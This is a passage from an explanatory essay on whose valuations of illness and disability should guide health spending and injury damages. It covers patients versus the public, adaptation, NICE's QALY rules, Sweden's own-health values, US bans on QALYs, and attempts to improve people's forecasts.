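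They can also argue that measures of mood miss some of what illness feels like. *Thinking about it* used 1,173 internet and telephone surveys from the United States and found that people's time trade-off answers were related to how often and how intensely they had negative thoughts about their health. A man might dread his next hospital visit for two minutes, several times a day. If a device prompted him to report his mood every hour and a half, his reports would seldom capture that dread.

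But missed moments like these are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and patients do not seem to be hiding their unhappiness. Loewenstein and Ubel's group telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half were told that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported equally high satisfaction, so patients who knew the survey was about their illness did not seem to be exaggerating.

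Loewenstein and Ubel object that, if those reports are right, a government guided only by feelings would have little reason to spend money preventing leg amputations, spinal injuries or kidney failure, because most people adapt to them. A defender of this approach could answer that the first months may be very bad, and that life satisfaction only partly recovers after a disability. This is a good answer for disability, but it gives no reason to prevent a condition that people get used to quickly and completely.

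### Capacities and meaning

Loewenstein and Ubel think that feelings matter but that people also reasonably care about other things. A wine expert enjoys an ordinary bottle less than a beginner does, but few experts would want to lose their expertise. Sigmund Freud, in pain from his last illness, refused anything stronger than aspirin because he wanted to think clearly. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, the legal scholar Adler (2013) argues more generally that people have preferences about things outside their own minds. A father may want his daughter to be safe after his death, although he will feel nothing either way.

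For illness, the most important of these other things is probably what a person is able to do. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum call these abilities "capabilities" and think governments should judge policies by them. A dialysis patient who can't spend a month travelling may be cheerful at home and still want to be able to go. If so, patients can be in a good mood and still be willing to give up years of life for a cure, without making a mistake.

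Loewenstein and Ubel also use an experiment on dying to argue that a life is worth more than the sum of its moments. People read about patients who lived to 70 and spent their last 30 days in intensive care. One patient did badly on pain, control over daily surroundings, a say in treatment, and support for the family. The others did better in one of these respects or in all four. Participants chose how much to shorten each better-off patient's life to make the two lives seem equally good. Three quarters were willing to shorten a healthy life in at least one comparison, and the median cut for an improvement in all four respects was 8.3 months.

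Suppose a month in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a life is worth the sum of its months. Giving up 8.3 healthy months for a better last month then makes sense only if that month improves by 8.3. Even a perfect month counts as only 1, so the bad one would have to count as −7.3 or lower. That would make a month of poor intensive care more than seven times as bad as a healthy month is good. Loewenstein and Ubel think it more likely that people care about how a life ends, beyond how the ending feels.

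Someone who believes that only feelings matter would instead explain these answers by the focusing illusion. The participants, who were judging dying as outsiders, had just read four facts about one month of a 70-year life, so they may have given that month far too much weight. The experiment can't rule this out.

Loewenstein and Ubel rely on people's preferences, which their opponents suspect rest on bad forecasts. Evidence that people keep a preference after someone corrects their forecast would help to settle the disagreement, so the result about paraplegia and the other three conditions matters more than the stories about wine and Freud. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policymakers need measures of both preferences and feelings, in a mixture that depends on the case, but they offer no general rule for mixing them.

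### What only insiders know

Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can value certain conditions at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which people can't truly know about until it happens to them. Such an experience may also change what people want. Villiger (2024) surveys the debate, which began with the philosopher L. A. Paul's work. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't know what it would be like for them, so they can't work out how good it would be, and the usual methods of rational choice fail.

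If serious illness is like this, outsiders can't get their valuations right by thinking more carefully, because they lack the information they need. The argument that patients know better is also the one researchers use most often. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, collected arguments from 82 articles on whether patients or the public value health states more accurately. They concluded that values based on experience are probably more accurate overall, mainly because patients are better informed, but they called this inconclusive.

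Insiders know things that a description leaves out. One article in the review suggests that someone with multiple sclerosis may find that everyday annoyances no longer bother her. A healthy person who reads a list of symptoms is unlikely to think of that. Insiders may also see differences that outsiders miss. A healthy person may think being paralysed on one side is so bad that losing one's speech as well would add little, but a patient who is paralysed and can still talk knows that speech makes an enormous difference.

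Knowing what a condition is like comes in degrees. Someone who has spent two months on crutches, or has a paraplegic sister, knows a little about life with paraplegia. A valuation compares two conditions, while most insiders have recent experience of only one. Patients may have as much trouble telling mild problems apart as healthy people have telling severe ones apart, because their own health gives them a different point of comparison. Former patients have lived in both conditions, but they valued the illness lower than current patients did, and it is not clear which group is right.

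People also may not learn from experience how much a condition matters. Two patients can know exactly how tiring dialysis is and still disagree about whether five more years with their children are worth the tiredness, and neither knows a fact about dialysis that would prove the other wrong.

### Contentment and real loss

In a passage that Helgesson and colleagues quote, Wolff and colleagues (2012) discuss the "happy slave", who is content and prefers slavery to freedom. Many philosophers think that slavery still damages his real interests, because choice, freedom and opportunity matter even for someone who doesn't miss them. If contentment were all that mattered, a master could improve his slaves' lives by crushing their hopes.

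This goes further than Loewenstein and Ubel's argument, which relies on people's own preferences to show that mood isn't everything. The slave's preferences have adapted along with his feelings, so neither is a good guide to how he is doing. Moller's widow, who has recovered from her grief but may no longer grasp what she lost, is a milder case.

The dialysis patients are content, but unlike the happy slave, they still want what they lack, and many would give up years of life to be healthy. The happy slave is more like a patient who has adapted so thoroughly that she would give up nothing for a cure. She may be right that she has lost little, or she may have stopped wanting what she can't have.

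An outsider should be careful about concluding that a contented patient is like a happy slave. If he treats every surprising report of contentment as a sign of damaged judgment, no insider could ever correct him. We trust our judgment about slavery because we have reasons to condemn it that don't depend on how slaves feel, such as the master's power over them. An illness involves no master, so rejecting a contented patient's valuation requires other evidence, which might come from how she became content.

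### Which kinds of adaptation support an insider's valuation?

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) ask in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally questionable basis for sharing out resources, and their answer depends on the kind of adaptation. The table lists the kinds that Helgesson and colleagues quote from the article, with a judgment of how far each supports the insider's valuation.

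| Kind of adaptation | What happens | Does it support the insider's valuation? |
|---|---|---|
| New skills | She gets better at using the abilities she still has | Yes |
| Changed activities | A paralysed cyclist gets his exercise in a wheelchair instead | Yes |
| Changed goals | He loses interest in exercise and cares about something else | Disputed |
| New idea of health | She no longer thinks of her condition as ill health | Disputed |
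| Stoicism | He lets his happiness depend only on what he thinks he can achieve | Disputed |
| Lowered expectations | She resigns herself to achieving less | Weakly, if at all |
| Denial | He won't admit how badly his body works | No |
| Forgetting full health | She no longer realises what good health would let her do | No |

The judgments at the top and bottom are the easiest to defend. A patient who has learned new skills has a better life than an outsider expects, so the outsider has made a factual mistake. When a patient is in denial or has forgotten what good health is like, the mistake is the patient's, and Menzel and colleagues think that such mistakes should not influence social policy.

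In the cases in the middle of the table, nobody has to be wrong about a fact. A runner who loses the use of her legs and becomes absorbed in local history may be as satisfied as before. She has lost a great deal by the standard of her old goals but very little by that of her new ones. Whether her new valuation should count depends on whether she could endorse the change, perhaps because she discovered something worth doing, or whether it only made her situation bearable.

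Stoicism is just as hard to classify. Helgesson and colleagues list it as an argument both for using patients' values and for using the public's, and support both with the same sentence from Menzel and colleagues. Some people admire a patient who wants only what he can get, others think he has given up, and the patient himself may not be sure who is right.

The dialysis patients show little sign of denial or of having forgotten the advantages of good health, the two problems that count most clearly against insiders' valuations. They rated their general health as poor, which people in denial would be unlikely to do. They also overestimated how happy good health would make them, whereas people who had forgotten its advantages should underestimate this. They may still have forgotten what good health would let them do, since nobody asked them about that.

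For most patients, researchers know only the final valuation. Suppose a woman values life after an amputation at 0.4 in the first month and 0.7 three years later. If learning to use an artificial leg added 0.2 and denial added 0.1, the value to use would be 0.6, excluding denial, but a time trade-off gives only the 0.7. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, think valuations should show how patients adapted. Researchers could partly do this by comparing what patients say they can do with what they are observed doing, which would reveal new skills and denial. Such checks would not distinguish stoicism from lowered expectations.

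### Can people whom an event has changed guide those deciding beforehand?

In *Transformative treatments*, Paul and Healy (2018) imagine an experiment in which psychologists choose students at random and have a vampire bite them. Afterwards, the bitten students love being vampires and would never go back, while the unbitten ones feel the same about vampires as before. It would be silly to conclude that students had always wanted to be vampires without knowing it. Paul and Healy use the example to distinguish events that satisfy people by revealing what they wanted all along from events that satisfy people by changing what they want.

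In real studies, it is hard to tell which has happened. Suppose a randomised trial shows that an economics course makes students more selfish. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have helped them act on preferences they already had. Both explanations predict the same difference between students who took the course and students who didn't. Asking the students doesn't settle it either, because indoctrinated students might also say they now see things clearly.

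Comparison with a control group also fails if the event replaced people's preferences. A control group is useful because it shows what the treated people would have been like without the treatment. But if the treatment changed what they most care about, researchers are comparing two populations with different values. Paul and Healy think that having a child, fighting in a war, converting to a religion and suffering massive physical trauma may all change people in this way.

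Their paper is about study design, but a person who has to decide before the event faces a similar problem. Suppose a cellist with a tumour in her hand must choose between amputation and a riskier operation that might save the hand. She learns that amputees rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average. If many of them found that music had mattered less to them than they thought, their rating is good evidence for her. If they stopped caring about music and came to care about other things, she can learn from their rating how satisfied she may become, but not whether her life will contain what she now thinks makes it worth living.

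A person facing amputation has reason to take amputees' average rating of their lives seriously, because she will be living that later life. But she must also decide how much weight to give goals she has now and may not have later, and she can't settle that from the average. Even when an event changes nobody's values, an average can't show how she will respond, because no study can observe the same person with and without the amputation at the same time.

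The problem seems less serious for dialysis and colostomies, because patients still want normal kidneys and bowels, as they did before they became ill. Among the adaptations in the table, learning skills mostly leaves people's goals unchanged, so their experience is a good guide for someone who shares those goals. The experience of people who adapt by changing their goals is a much weaker guide.

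### Do ill people want different things?

Patients' and the public's valuations may differ because patients know more or because they have different preferences. If patients only know more, an outsider who wants a well-informed valuation should use theirs. But if they also have different preferences, using their valuations gives those preferences priority over everyone else's, and patients' better information is not enough to justify that.

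Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, looked for a way to distinguish the effect of knowing more about a condition from the effect of having different preferences. People with severe depression probably know more about depression than others do, but they have no special knowledge of pain. If they value freedom from pain differently from other people, better information can't be the reason.

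Elliott and Tsuchiya reanalysed a British survey in which 802 people made ten choices each between two imaginary lives. Each life consisted of six months to ten years in a described state of health, followed by death. Among the respondents who also reported their own health, they compared 59 people who had severe or extreme anxiety or depression with 130 who did not but were similar in age, sex, education and marital status. The table shows how much value a year of life loses when pain is added to it, on the same scale as a time trade-off.

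| Pain or discomfort | Loss, according to people with severe anxiety or depression | Loss, according to similar people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Moderate | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Severe | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Extreme | 0.64 | 0.38 |

Anxious or depressed people judged every level of pain to be worse than the comparison group did. Elliott and Tsuchiya take this as evidence that they have different preferences. But these 59 people did not differ reliably from the comparison group in how they valued anxiety and depression.

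The evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. People with severe anxiety or depression apparently thought slight pain was worse than moderate pain, which is probably noise. In the two main analyses, one for anxiety or depression and one for pain, only two of the 40 comparisons passed the 5% threshold, as many as chance would produce on average. Both were about pain, and the results for all four levels of pain go in the same direction. But each level is compared with having no pain, so one poor estimate of that baseline would shift all four together. A statistical model that allowed for differences between the groups did not fit the choices better than one that ignored them.

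A quarter of the 59 also had severe pain, so they had some special knowledge of it. Elliott and Tsuchiya reply that experience of pain, where it made any difference, led people to rate pain as less bad, so it should have reduced the gap. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a depressed person who imagines being in pain may picture how she would cope with it in her present state, even if the description mentions no depression. Newly widowed Germans expected their future to be more like their present than it turned out to be. If depressed people do the same, the table shows a forecasting error rather than a difference in what people want.

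Much larger studies show that patients and the public give different weights to different problems. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of 3,376 patients with eight conditions, who rated their own health, and 2,997 members of the public, who rated imaginary states. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public's, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In an American comparison that included more than 74,000 patients, patients gave the most weight to trouble with usual activities, while the public gave the most to pain and trouble with self-care. This fits the Sheffield result, in which the public overrated problems with walking relative to problems with usual activities.

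Such studies can't show why the weights differ. A patient who minds losing her usual activities more than a healthy person expects to may know better what the loss is like, or may care more about those activities. Elliott and Tsuchiya's method could separate these explanations, but it requires many more people with severe problems than an ordinary survey includes.

If preferences do differ and each group values only its own condition, people in a worse condition may give it a higher value than people in a better one give theirs. Suppose people with moderate pain value their health at 0.6, and people with the same pain who also have trouble walking value theirs at 0.7. Restoring someone's ability to walk would then count as a loss of 0.1. Both groups could be reporting accurately, so the error would come from combining the answers of people who want different things.

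### Correcting a forecast without replacing a valuation

The dialysis studies give outsiders good reason to revise their beliefs about how patients feel. An outsider who does so can correct that part of her valuation and keep the rest. In an invented example, a healthy woman values a year on dialysis at 0.40, a loss of 0.60. Half of the loss comes from the misery she expects, and half from the work, travel and independence she thinks she would lose. Healthy people in the Michigan study expected a fall in mood about eight times as large as the measured difference. If she cuts the misery part to an eighth, from 0.30 to about 0.04, her valuation rises to 0.66.

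That is higher than the 0.57 that haemodialysis patients gave their own health. She has learned from insiders without adopting their valuation, and would now overshoot if she copied them, as step 4 recommends.

Patients can correct their valuations in the same way. Suppose a patient values a year in his condition at 0.57, and 0.20 of the 0.43 he thinks he has lost is the better mood he expects health would bring. The Michigan patients overestimated that benefit about fourfold, so he should cut the 0.20 to 0.05, which raises his valuation to 0.72. The gap between the two valuations shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06, although neither person has deferred to the other.

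The calculation assumes that people can say how much of a valuation is due to expected feelings, which may be hard. The woman may also be wrong about the other half of her loss, because she may not know that some patients have dialysis at home or that many keep working. Insiders are better placed to tell her, since they know what patients can do as well as how they feel. Once she knows this, she may still care more than the patient does about losing three afternoons a week, and research on forecasting errors can't show that either of them is mistaken about that.

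## Whose valuations should health systems and courts use?

In the last example, the healthy woman and the patient ended up valuing a year on dialysis at 0.66 and 0.72, and they don't have to agree. But a public health system compares treatments for many conditions, so it needs one value for each condition, and whichever value it picks will help some patients and disadvantage others.

### Prolonging a life or curing the illness

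In the 1978 comparison, patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56 and the public at 0.39. Suppose one treatment extends a patient's life by ten years on dialysis, and another replaces ten years on dialysis with ten years of full health. If a year on dialysis is worth *h* QALYs, the first treatment gains 10 × *h* QALYs and the second gains 10 × (1 − *h*).

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their price. Since April 2026 it has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY gained. The table shows the gains and the spending they would justify at £25,000 per QALY.

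| Treatment | By patients' value | By the public's value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years on dialysis | 5.6 QALYs (£140,000) | 3.9 QALYs (£97,500) |
| Ten years of full health instead of dialysis | 4.4 QALYs (£110,000) | 6.1 QALYs (£152,500) |

Each column adds up to ten, so when patients rate their lives highly, the case for keeping them alive gets stronger and the case for curing them with the transplant many of them want gets weaker.

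How much the choice between patients' and the public's valuations matters depends on how far apart they are. With the averages that Morimoto and Fukui pooled, 0.566 and 0.526, ten more years on dialysis would gain 5.7 or 5.3 QALYs. The choice would then make a difference of £10,000, rather than the £42,500 in the table.

### Public values in the United Kingdom

NICE uses the public's valuations of health. According to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE's manuals require a representative sample of the UK population and a choice-based method. Patients describe their own health in the EQ-5D questionnaire, and researchers convert their answers into a number using a "value set", which reflects how bad the public, as outsiders, judge each condition to be.

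The five-level version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, distinguishes 3,125 health states. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023, nearly all by video call, and each adult valued ten states by time trade-off. Together they covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated the rest. The worst state was valued at −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the older British values from the 1990s. But anxiety or depression and problems with usual activities now lower the value more than they did then.

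On those two problems, the British public has moved closer to insiders. In the studies that Brazier and colleagues compared, patients had also given more weight than the public to anxiety and depression, or to usual activities. Opinions may have changed in thirty years, but the new questionnaire also divides each problem into more levels, which may explain some of the shift.

Before adopting the new values, NICE commissioned researchers to recalculate 39 past appraisals. In every one, total QALYs rose both for the new treatment and for the one it would replace, so patients' lives scored higher overall under the new values than under the old ones. The results differed by type of medicine.

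| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

As with dialysis, when ill health counts as less bad, an added year of it is worth more and relief from it is worth less. The last column is the reciprocal of the one before, because the cost per QALY is the cost divided by the QALYs gained, and 1 / 0.63 is about 1.59. A migraine drug that used to cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost about £31,800, and one that used to cost £25,000 would cost about £39,700, above NICE's range.

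NICE warns that the figure of 58.8% comes from only 11 decisions. The medicines also gained very few QALYs, so a small price cut could undo much of the change, and NICE does not expect patients to lose much access. It still names people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who may lose out. Lamb (2026), writing for the trade association of British drug companies in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. The association's own review of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose some medicines. Its members sell those medicines, but its results agree in direction with NICE's.

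Both sets of values came from the general public, so a cost per QALY can rise by more than half even when no insiders' values are used. If NICE used insiders' values and these were higher still, the cost per QALY would rise further. Depression might be an exception, because people who have had mental health problems sometimes give those health states lower values than the public does.

NICE also gives extra weight to severe conditions, which complicates the choice. It multiplies a treatment's QALYs by 1.2 if the condition costs a patient at least 12 future QALYs, and by 1.7 if it costs at least 18. Imagine a patient who would have 22 QALYs ahead of her in normal health but can expect ten years on dialysis. By patients' values she loses 22 − 5.6 = 16.4 QALYs, so the weight is 1.2. By the public's she loses 18.1, so it is 1.7. An extra year on dialysis then counts as 0.56 × 1.2 = 0.67 or 0.39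 × 1.7 = 0.66, practically the same. But replacing a year on dialysis with a year of full health counts as 0.53 by patients' values and 1.04 by the public's. In this example, the weighting cancels the disagreement about prolonging her life and makes the one about curing her much bigger. (NICE also applies a test based on the proportion of QALYs lost, which she would not meet.)

### Own-health values in Sweden

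Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers "appraisals of persons in the health condition in question" to the public's estimates of a condition described to them. Brazier and colleagues describe a Swedish value set by Burström and colleagues that fits this preference. In the general-population survey that found so few people with severe mobility problems, respondents described their own health on the three-level EQ-5D and valued it by time trade-off over ten years. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of problem lowered the value and found that anxiety and depression lowered it most.

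This avoids asking people to imagine an illness, but it leaves gaps. About 40% of the Swedish respondents reported no problems at all, and only 148 of the 243 possible health states appeared in the survey, so researchers have to estimate values for the rest with the model. Brazier and colleagues argue that these gaps can matter even when the missing states are rare in the general population, because those states may be common among the patients who would take a medicine and may decide whether it is worth its price. They also worry about the quality of the answers, because people did the trade-off once, with no interviewer to help and no practice question.

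Unlike Sweden's, the agencies that Brazier and colleagues list for Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom all preferred the public's values for imagined health states. But Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted people's valuations of their own health.

### Limits on QALYs in American programs

American law restricts the use of QALYs, regardless of whose valuations they use. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, from using QALYs and similar measures to decide what it covers and how much it pays. *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group PIPC, notes that the Inflation Reduction Act contains further safeguards for Medicare. The ban does not apply to Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes and many disabled people, or to health care for veterans.

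In February 2024, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208, along party lines, to extend the ban to all federal health programs, according to Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’ in federal health*. The bill also banned "similar measures", and Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against ‘Similar Measures’* reports that a leading Democrat considered it a way to undermine the Biden administration's efforts to lower drug prices. The bill did not become law. Its supporters introduced a new version in June 2025, and Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), a bill tracker, shows no action since it went to committee.

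Former members of Congress from both parties nonetheless oppose QALYs. In Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026), they argue that health programs use QALYs to refuse treatment to people whose quality of life others consider too low. One of them has a child with Down syndrome, and they doubt anyone can judge the quality of life of someone with such a condition. They cite the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that condemned the measure in 2019.

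The arithmetic supports part of their complaint. Saving the life of someone who will then have ten healthy years gains 10 QALYs. Giving a dialysis patient ten more years gains 5.6 QALYs by patients' values and 3.9 by the public's, so her existing illness weakens her claim to life-saving treatment. Using patients' values would narrow this gap. It would close only if patients valued life on dialysis at 1, the same as full health, and then curing them would gain no QALYs.

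A program could instead count every added year of life as 1, whatever the patient's health. That treats the two patients equally, but it oddly makes ten years of full health worth 14.4 QALYs to the patient on dialysis and 10 to someone who was never ill. Her ten added years would count as 10, and making them healthy years would add another 4.4. Any rule that counts disabled people's added years in full and still gives credit for curing them has a similar result.

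Banning QALYs avoids these problems but does not settle whose judgment should guide spending. Medicare still has to decide what to pay for, and its decisions will reflect somebody's view of how bad each illness is, even if nobody expresses that view as a number.

### The arguments for each source

Helgesson and colleagues sorted the arguments in the 82 articles they reviewed into 16 for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. Many mirror each other. Supporters of each group's values say that the other group misjudges adaptation and can't picture a state of health far from its own, and that using their preferred group's values protects patients. The table gives the main arguments that mirror each other less closely, with the weak point of each.

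| Argument | Supports | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know what the condition is like | Patients | They may have forgotten what full health is like |
| Patients are the people a decision affects most | Patients | It also affects healthy people who will fall ill later |
| Taxpayers fund the service, so they should decide how it spends their money | Public | It concerns who should decide, not who judges the condition accurately |
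| Public health care is insurance, so the values people hold before they fall ill should count | Public | Those values may rest on bad forecasts |
| The public has no stake in any one treatment | Public | Patients' values are usually higher, which weakens the case for curing them |

Helgesson and colleagues think the taxpayer argument has nothing to do with accuracy. Someone can believe that voters should set health priorities without believing that voters know what dialysis is like. Voters also decide how much to spend on flood defences, but rely on engineers to predict how high the water will rise.

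A second problem with the argument is that a value set does not record how the public wants its money spent. Rowen's 1,200 adults said how many years of their own lives they would give up, but were not asked to choose between patients. A person might trade very little time to avoid a disability and still want the health service to put disabled people first. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, describes a similar tension within NICE. The new values are likely to make life-extending cancer drugs for dying patients look like better value, although NICE's severity weighting has given such drugs relatively low priority.

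Someone who takes the taxpayer argument seriously should want taxpayers to be well informed. A taxpayer who supports spending on dialysis patients because he thinks they are miserable would presumably want to know that they are mostly in a good mood. The decision would still be his, and he might want the money to go elsewhere, or find that he cares about their lost freedom and would still spend it on them.

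The insurance argument leads to much the same conclusion. People buy insurance before they know whether they will fall ill, which is a good reason to ask for their valuations in advance, but it does not justify letting them buy the wrong cover because of an avoidable mistake about life with the illness.

Patients who wanted to bias their answers in their own favour would report a low value for life with their condition if the treatment were a cure, but a high value if it kept them alive, as the dialysis table shows. Helgesson and colleagues dismiss the worry about such bias because patients' high values make treatments that improve their health look less worthwhile, but this argument doesn't apply to treatments that keep patients alive. Probably few patients answer strategically, but an agency that told them how it would use their answers could give them a reason to.

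### Informing the public first

Brazier and colleagues find it hard to justify relying only on insiders or only on uninformed members of the public. As a compromise, they prefer to keep the public's values but tell people more about each condition before they answer. In one study they describe, members of the public valued life with rheumatoid arthritis more highly after hearing recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted. Younger and healthier listeners were the most likely to raise their values. In another, people who learned about Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder, from patients' accounts gave values that did not differ reliably from patients'.

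Discussion among outsiders seems to change their valuations less. A panel of 15 members of the public valued 41 health states five times over six months, with a chance to discuss them, and their valuations did not change significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a modest change, but the result fits the idea that outsiders need information from insiders, not just more time to think about a short description.

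Brazier and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove that informed values are better. Researchers mostly know only that informed values are closer to patients' values, which would also happen if listeners simply copied the patients they had heard. Cost is another problem, because recordings are much easier to make for one disease than for the many combinations of problems in the EQ-5D, where the same trouble with washing might come from arthritis or a stroke.

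Brazier and colleagues advise health systems against calculating every result twice, once with each group's values. When the results disagreed, officials would need a rule for choosing between them. Without one, their decisions might be inconsistent and hard to defend if a company appealed in court.

### Compensation for injury

A jury that sets damages for a lost leg also values a condition from the outside. Part of the award covers lost earnings and medical bills, which don't depend on how the plaintiff feels. The rest covers pain and suffering and, in some American states, lost enjoyment of life, so jurors must put a price on years the plaintiff hasn't lived yet.

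The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Illusory Losses* (2008) that jurors, like other outsiders, are likely to overestimate how much lasting misery an injury causes. A trial may make this worse because it keeps their attention on the injury. On his account, awards will tend to be too high for injuries that people adapt to, such as the loss of a limb. They may be too low for conditions that people adapt to badly, such as chronic pain, ringing in the ears or depression. He suggests that a schedule of damages could correct these errors.

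In a hypothetical case, a jury expects an injury to lower a woman's life satisfaction by two points for 30 years and awards her $10,000 per point per year, or $600,000. If she regains 40% of the loss after the first year, the middle of the range that Oswald and Powdthavee found for disability, she loses 2 + 29 × 1.2 = 36.8 points over the period. At the same rate, the award would be $368,000, or $232,000 less.

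Plaintiffs can make the same mistake about themselves. In *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits* (2008), John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur argue that a recently injured plaintiff expects to go on suffering and so demands a large sum to settle. Lawsuits often take years, and by the time hers nears trial she may feel much better and accept less, so delay can help the two sides agree. If they don't, the case goes to jurors who are new to the injury and are likely to see it much as she did at the start.

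These arguments apply research on other outsiders to jurors, who have more information than a survey respondent reading a paragraph. Jurors may hear from the plaintiff, her family and her doctors. But much of what they hear comes through lawyers, and the plaintiff's lawyer has good reason not to emphasize how well she is coping.

In *Pain and Suffering Awards: They Shouldn't Be (Just) about Pain and Suffering* (2008), Ubel and Loewenstein object to basing either awards or health spending on feelings alone. They imagine a woman who loses the use of her legs but makes a full emotional recovery after a year. An award based only on her feelings would be $20,000, which most people would think far too low. They conclude that awards should also cover what an injured person can no longer do.

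Sunstein accepts that people can lose valuable abilities without becoming unhappier, and that courts may compensate them for the loss. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what jurors' large awards are currently for. The $600,000 was too high if jurors based it on a forecast of misery, but research on adaptation gives no reason to cut any part they awarded for never walking again. A single sum doesn't show how much they awarded for each. Courts could ask jurors for separate sums for suffering and for lost abilities, and use the research to correct only the sum for suffering, although some jurors might then count the same loss twice.

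Paying for lost abilities would also avoid penalising people who cope well. If awards depended only on suffering, a plaintiff who worked hard at her recovery would get less than one with the same injury who gave up. Helgesson and colleagues quote the same worry about health care, where patients who have made an effort to adapt could get lower priority than those who haven't, because treating them appears to bring less benefit.

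In *Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (2007), Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argue that courts should not award damages for the enjoyment of life that a disability supposedly takes away, because such awards endorse the belief that a disabled life is a worse one. They would still compensate people for harms such as physical pain and medical costs. A payment for lost abilities need not imply that the plaintiff's life is unhappy or worth less, because it can be based only on the fact that she could walk before the defendant injured her and now can't.

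Jurors' pessimism about disability usually raises awards to living plaintiffs, but it can lower awards to the families of disabled people who die. A few American states let families recover damages for a dead relative's lost enjoyment of life. Jurors who thought a disability had already taken most of that enjoyment would award the family less.

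## Can an outside adviser, human or artificial, predict better?

A juror who has never lost a leg has to forecast life without one, and so does a surgeon who advises a patient before an amputation. Psychologists have tried to improve such forecasts by changing what people think about before they answer. They have also given people a report from someone who has been through the event, instead of asking them to imagine it. More recently, researchers have tested how well language models predict people's satisfaction and choices.

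### Prompts that change a forecast

In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) tested two kinds of prompt. Some drew attention to other parts of life, as the football fans' lists of activities had done, and others to emotional adaptation. The adaptation prompts raised people's ratings of life with a disability, but the prompts about other parts of life made no significant difference.

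Hikmiah and Rahajeng (2020), in *Sawang-sinawang*, retested the prompts about the rest of life on 196 Indonesian students. The students imagined a sudden accident that left them permanently disabled, did one of three tasks, and then rated their quality of life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health).

| Task before the rating | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Say how the disability would change eight ordinary activities, such as paying bills or seeing friends | 44.95 |
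| List the five activities that took the most time yesterday and say how the disability would change each | 39.59 |
| List three things that would get worse, three that would stay the same and three that would get better | 49.88 |

Only the difference between the highest and lowest averages, about half a standard deviation, was statistically significant. Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that all three tasks weakened the focusing illusion, but every group did a task before giving a rating, so the trial can only compare the tasks with each other. The group sizes they report with these averages add up to 209, the number of students before they removed incomplete answers.

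The focusing account does not easily explain this ranking. Listing yesterday's activities produced the lowest ratings, although it is the task most like the one that moderated the football fans' forecasts. But like Ubel and colleagues' 2001 exercise, it kept attention on the disability. The task with the highest ratings required participants to think of three improvements, which may have raised the ratings by suggesting that there would be some.

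Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested whether prompting people to think about adaptation changes the value they place on life with paraplegia. They used a person trade-off, which compares programs that save different people's lives. If saving 125 people with paraplegia seems as good as saving 100 healthy people, a life with paraplegia has a value of 100/125, or 0.8. The 359 respondents considered either patients who already had paraplegia or patients who would develop it. Half of each group was first prompted to think about their own ability to adapt to bad events, including paraplegia.

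The exercise raised the value of saving both kinds of patient, though the increase was only just significant for new paraplegia. It also brought the two values within 2% of each other, about as close as a good forecast would put them. Suppose the first year of paraplegia is worth 0.4 and every later year 0.7. Over 30 years, a newly paralysed patient's average is (0.4 + 29 × 0.7) / 30 = 0.69, close to the 0.70 for someone who has already adapted, because the bad first year is only one of 30.

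A similar exercise made no significant difference when people valued their own imagined paraplegia by time trade-off or standard gamble. The person trade-off concerns other people's lives, so respondents who had just thought about adaptation may have become more reluctant to value a disabled life less, without changing their forecast much. Wittenberg (2007), in *Inability to Induce Adaptation in Utilities for Hypothetical Health States*, told 355 adults when an imaginary disease had begun, but this smaller hint did not lead them to allow for adaptation in a standard gamble.

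Higher ratings are also not necessarily more accurate. If an adviser encourages everyone to expect adaptation, forecasts about dialysis should improve, but forecasts about long-term poverty, where Germans' life satisfaction hardly recovered, could get worse. Gilbert's team describes attempts to improve people's imagining as disappointing in an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants. Some attempts failed, and others worked only in limited circumstances. The team was seeking money to study an alternative, but the experiments on disability support its assessment.

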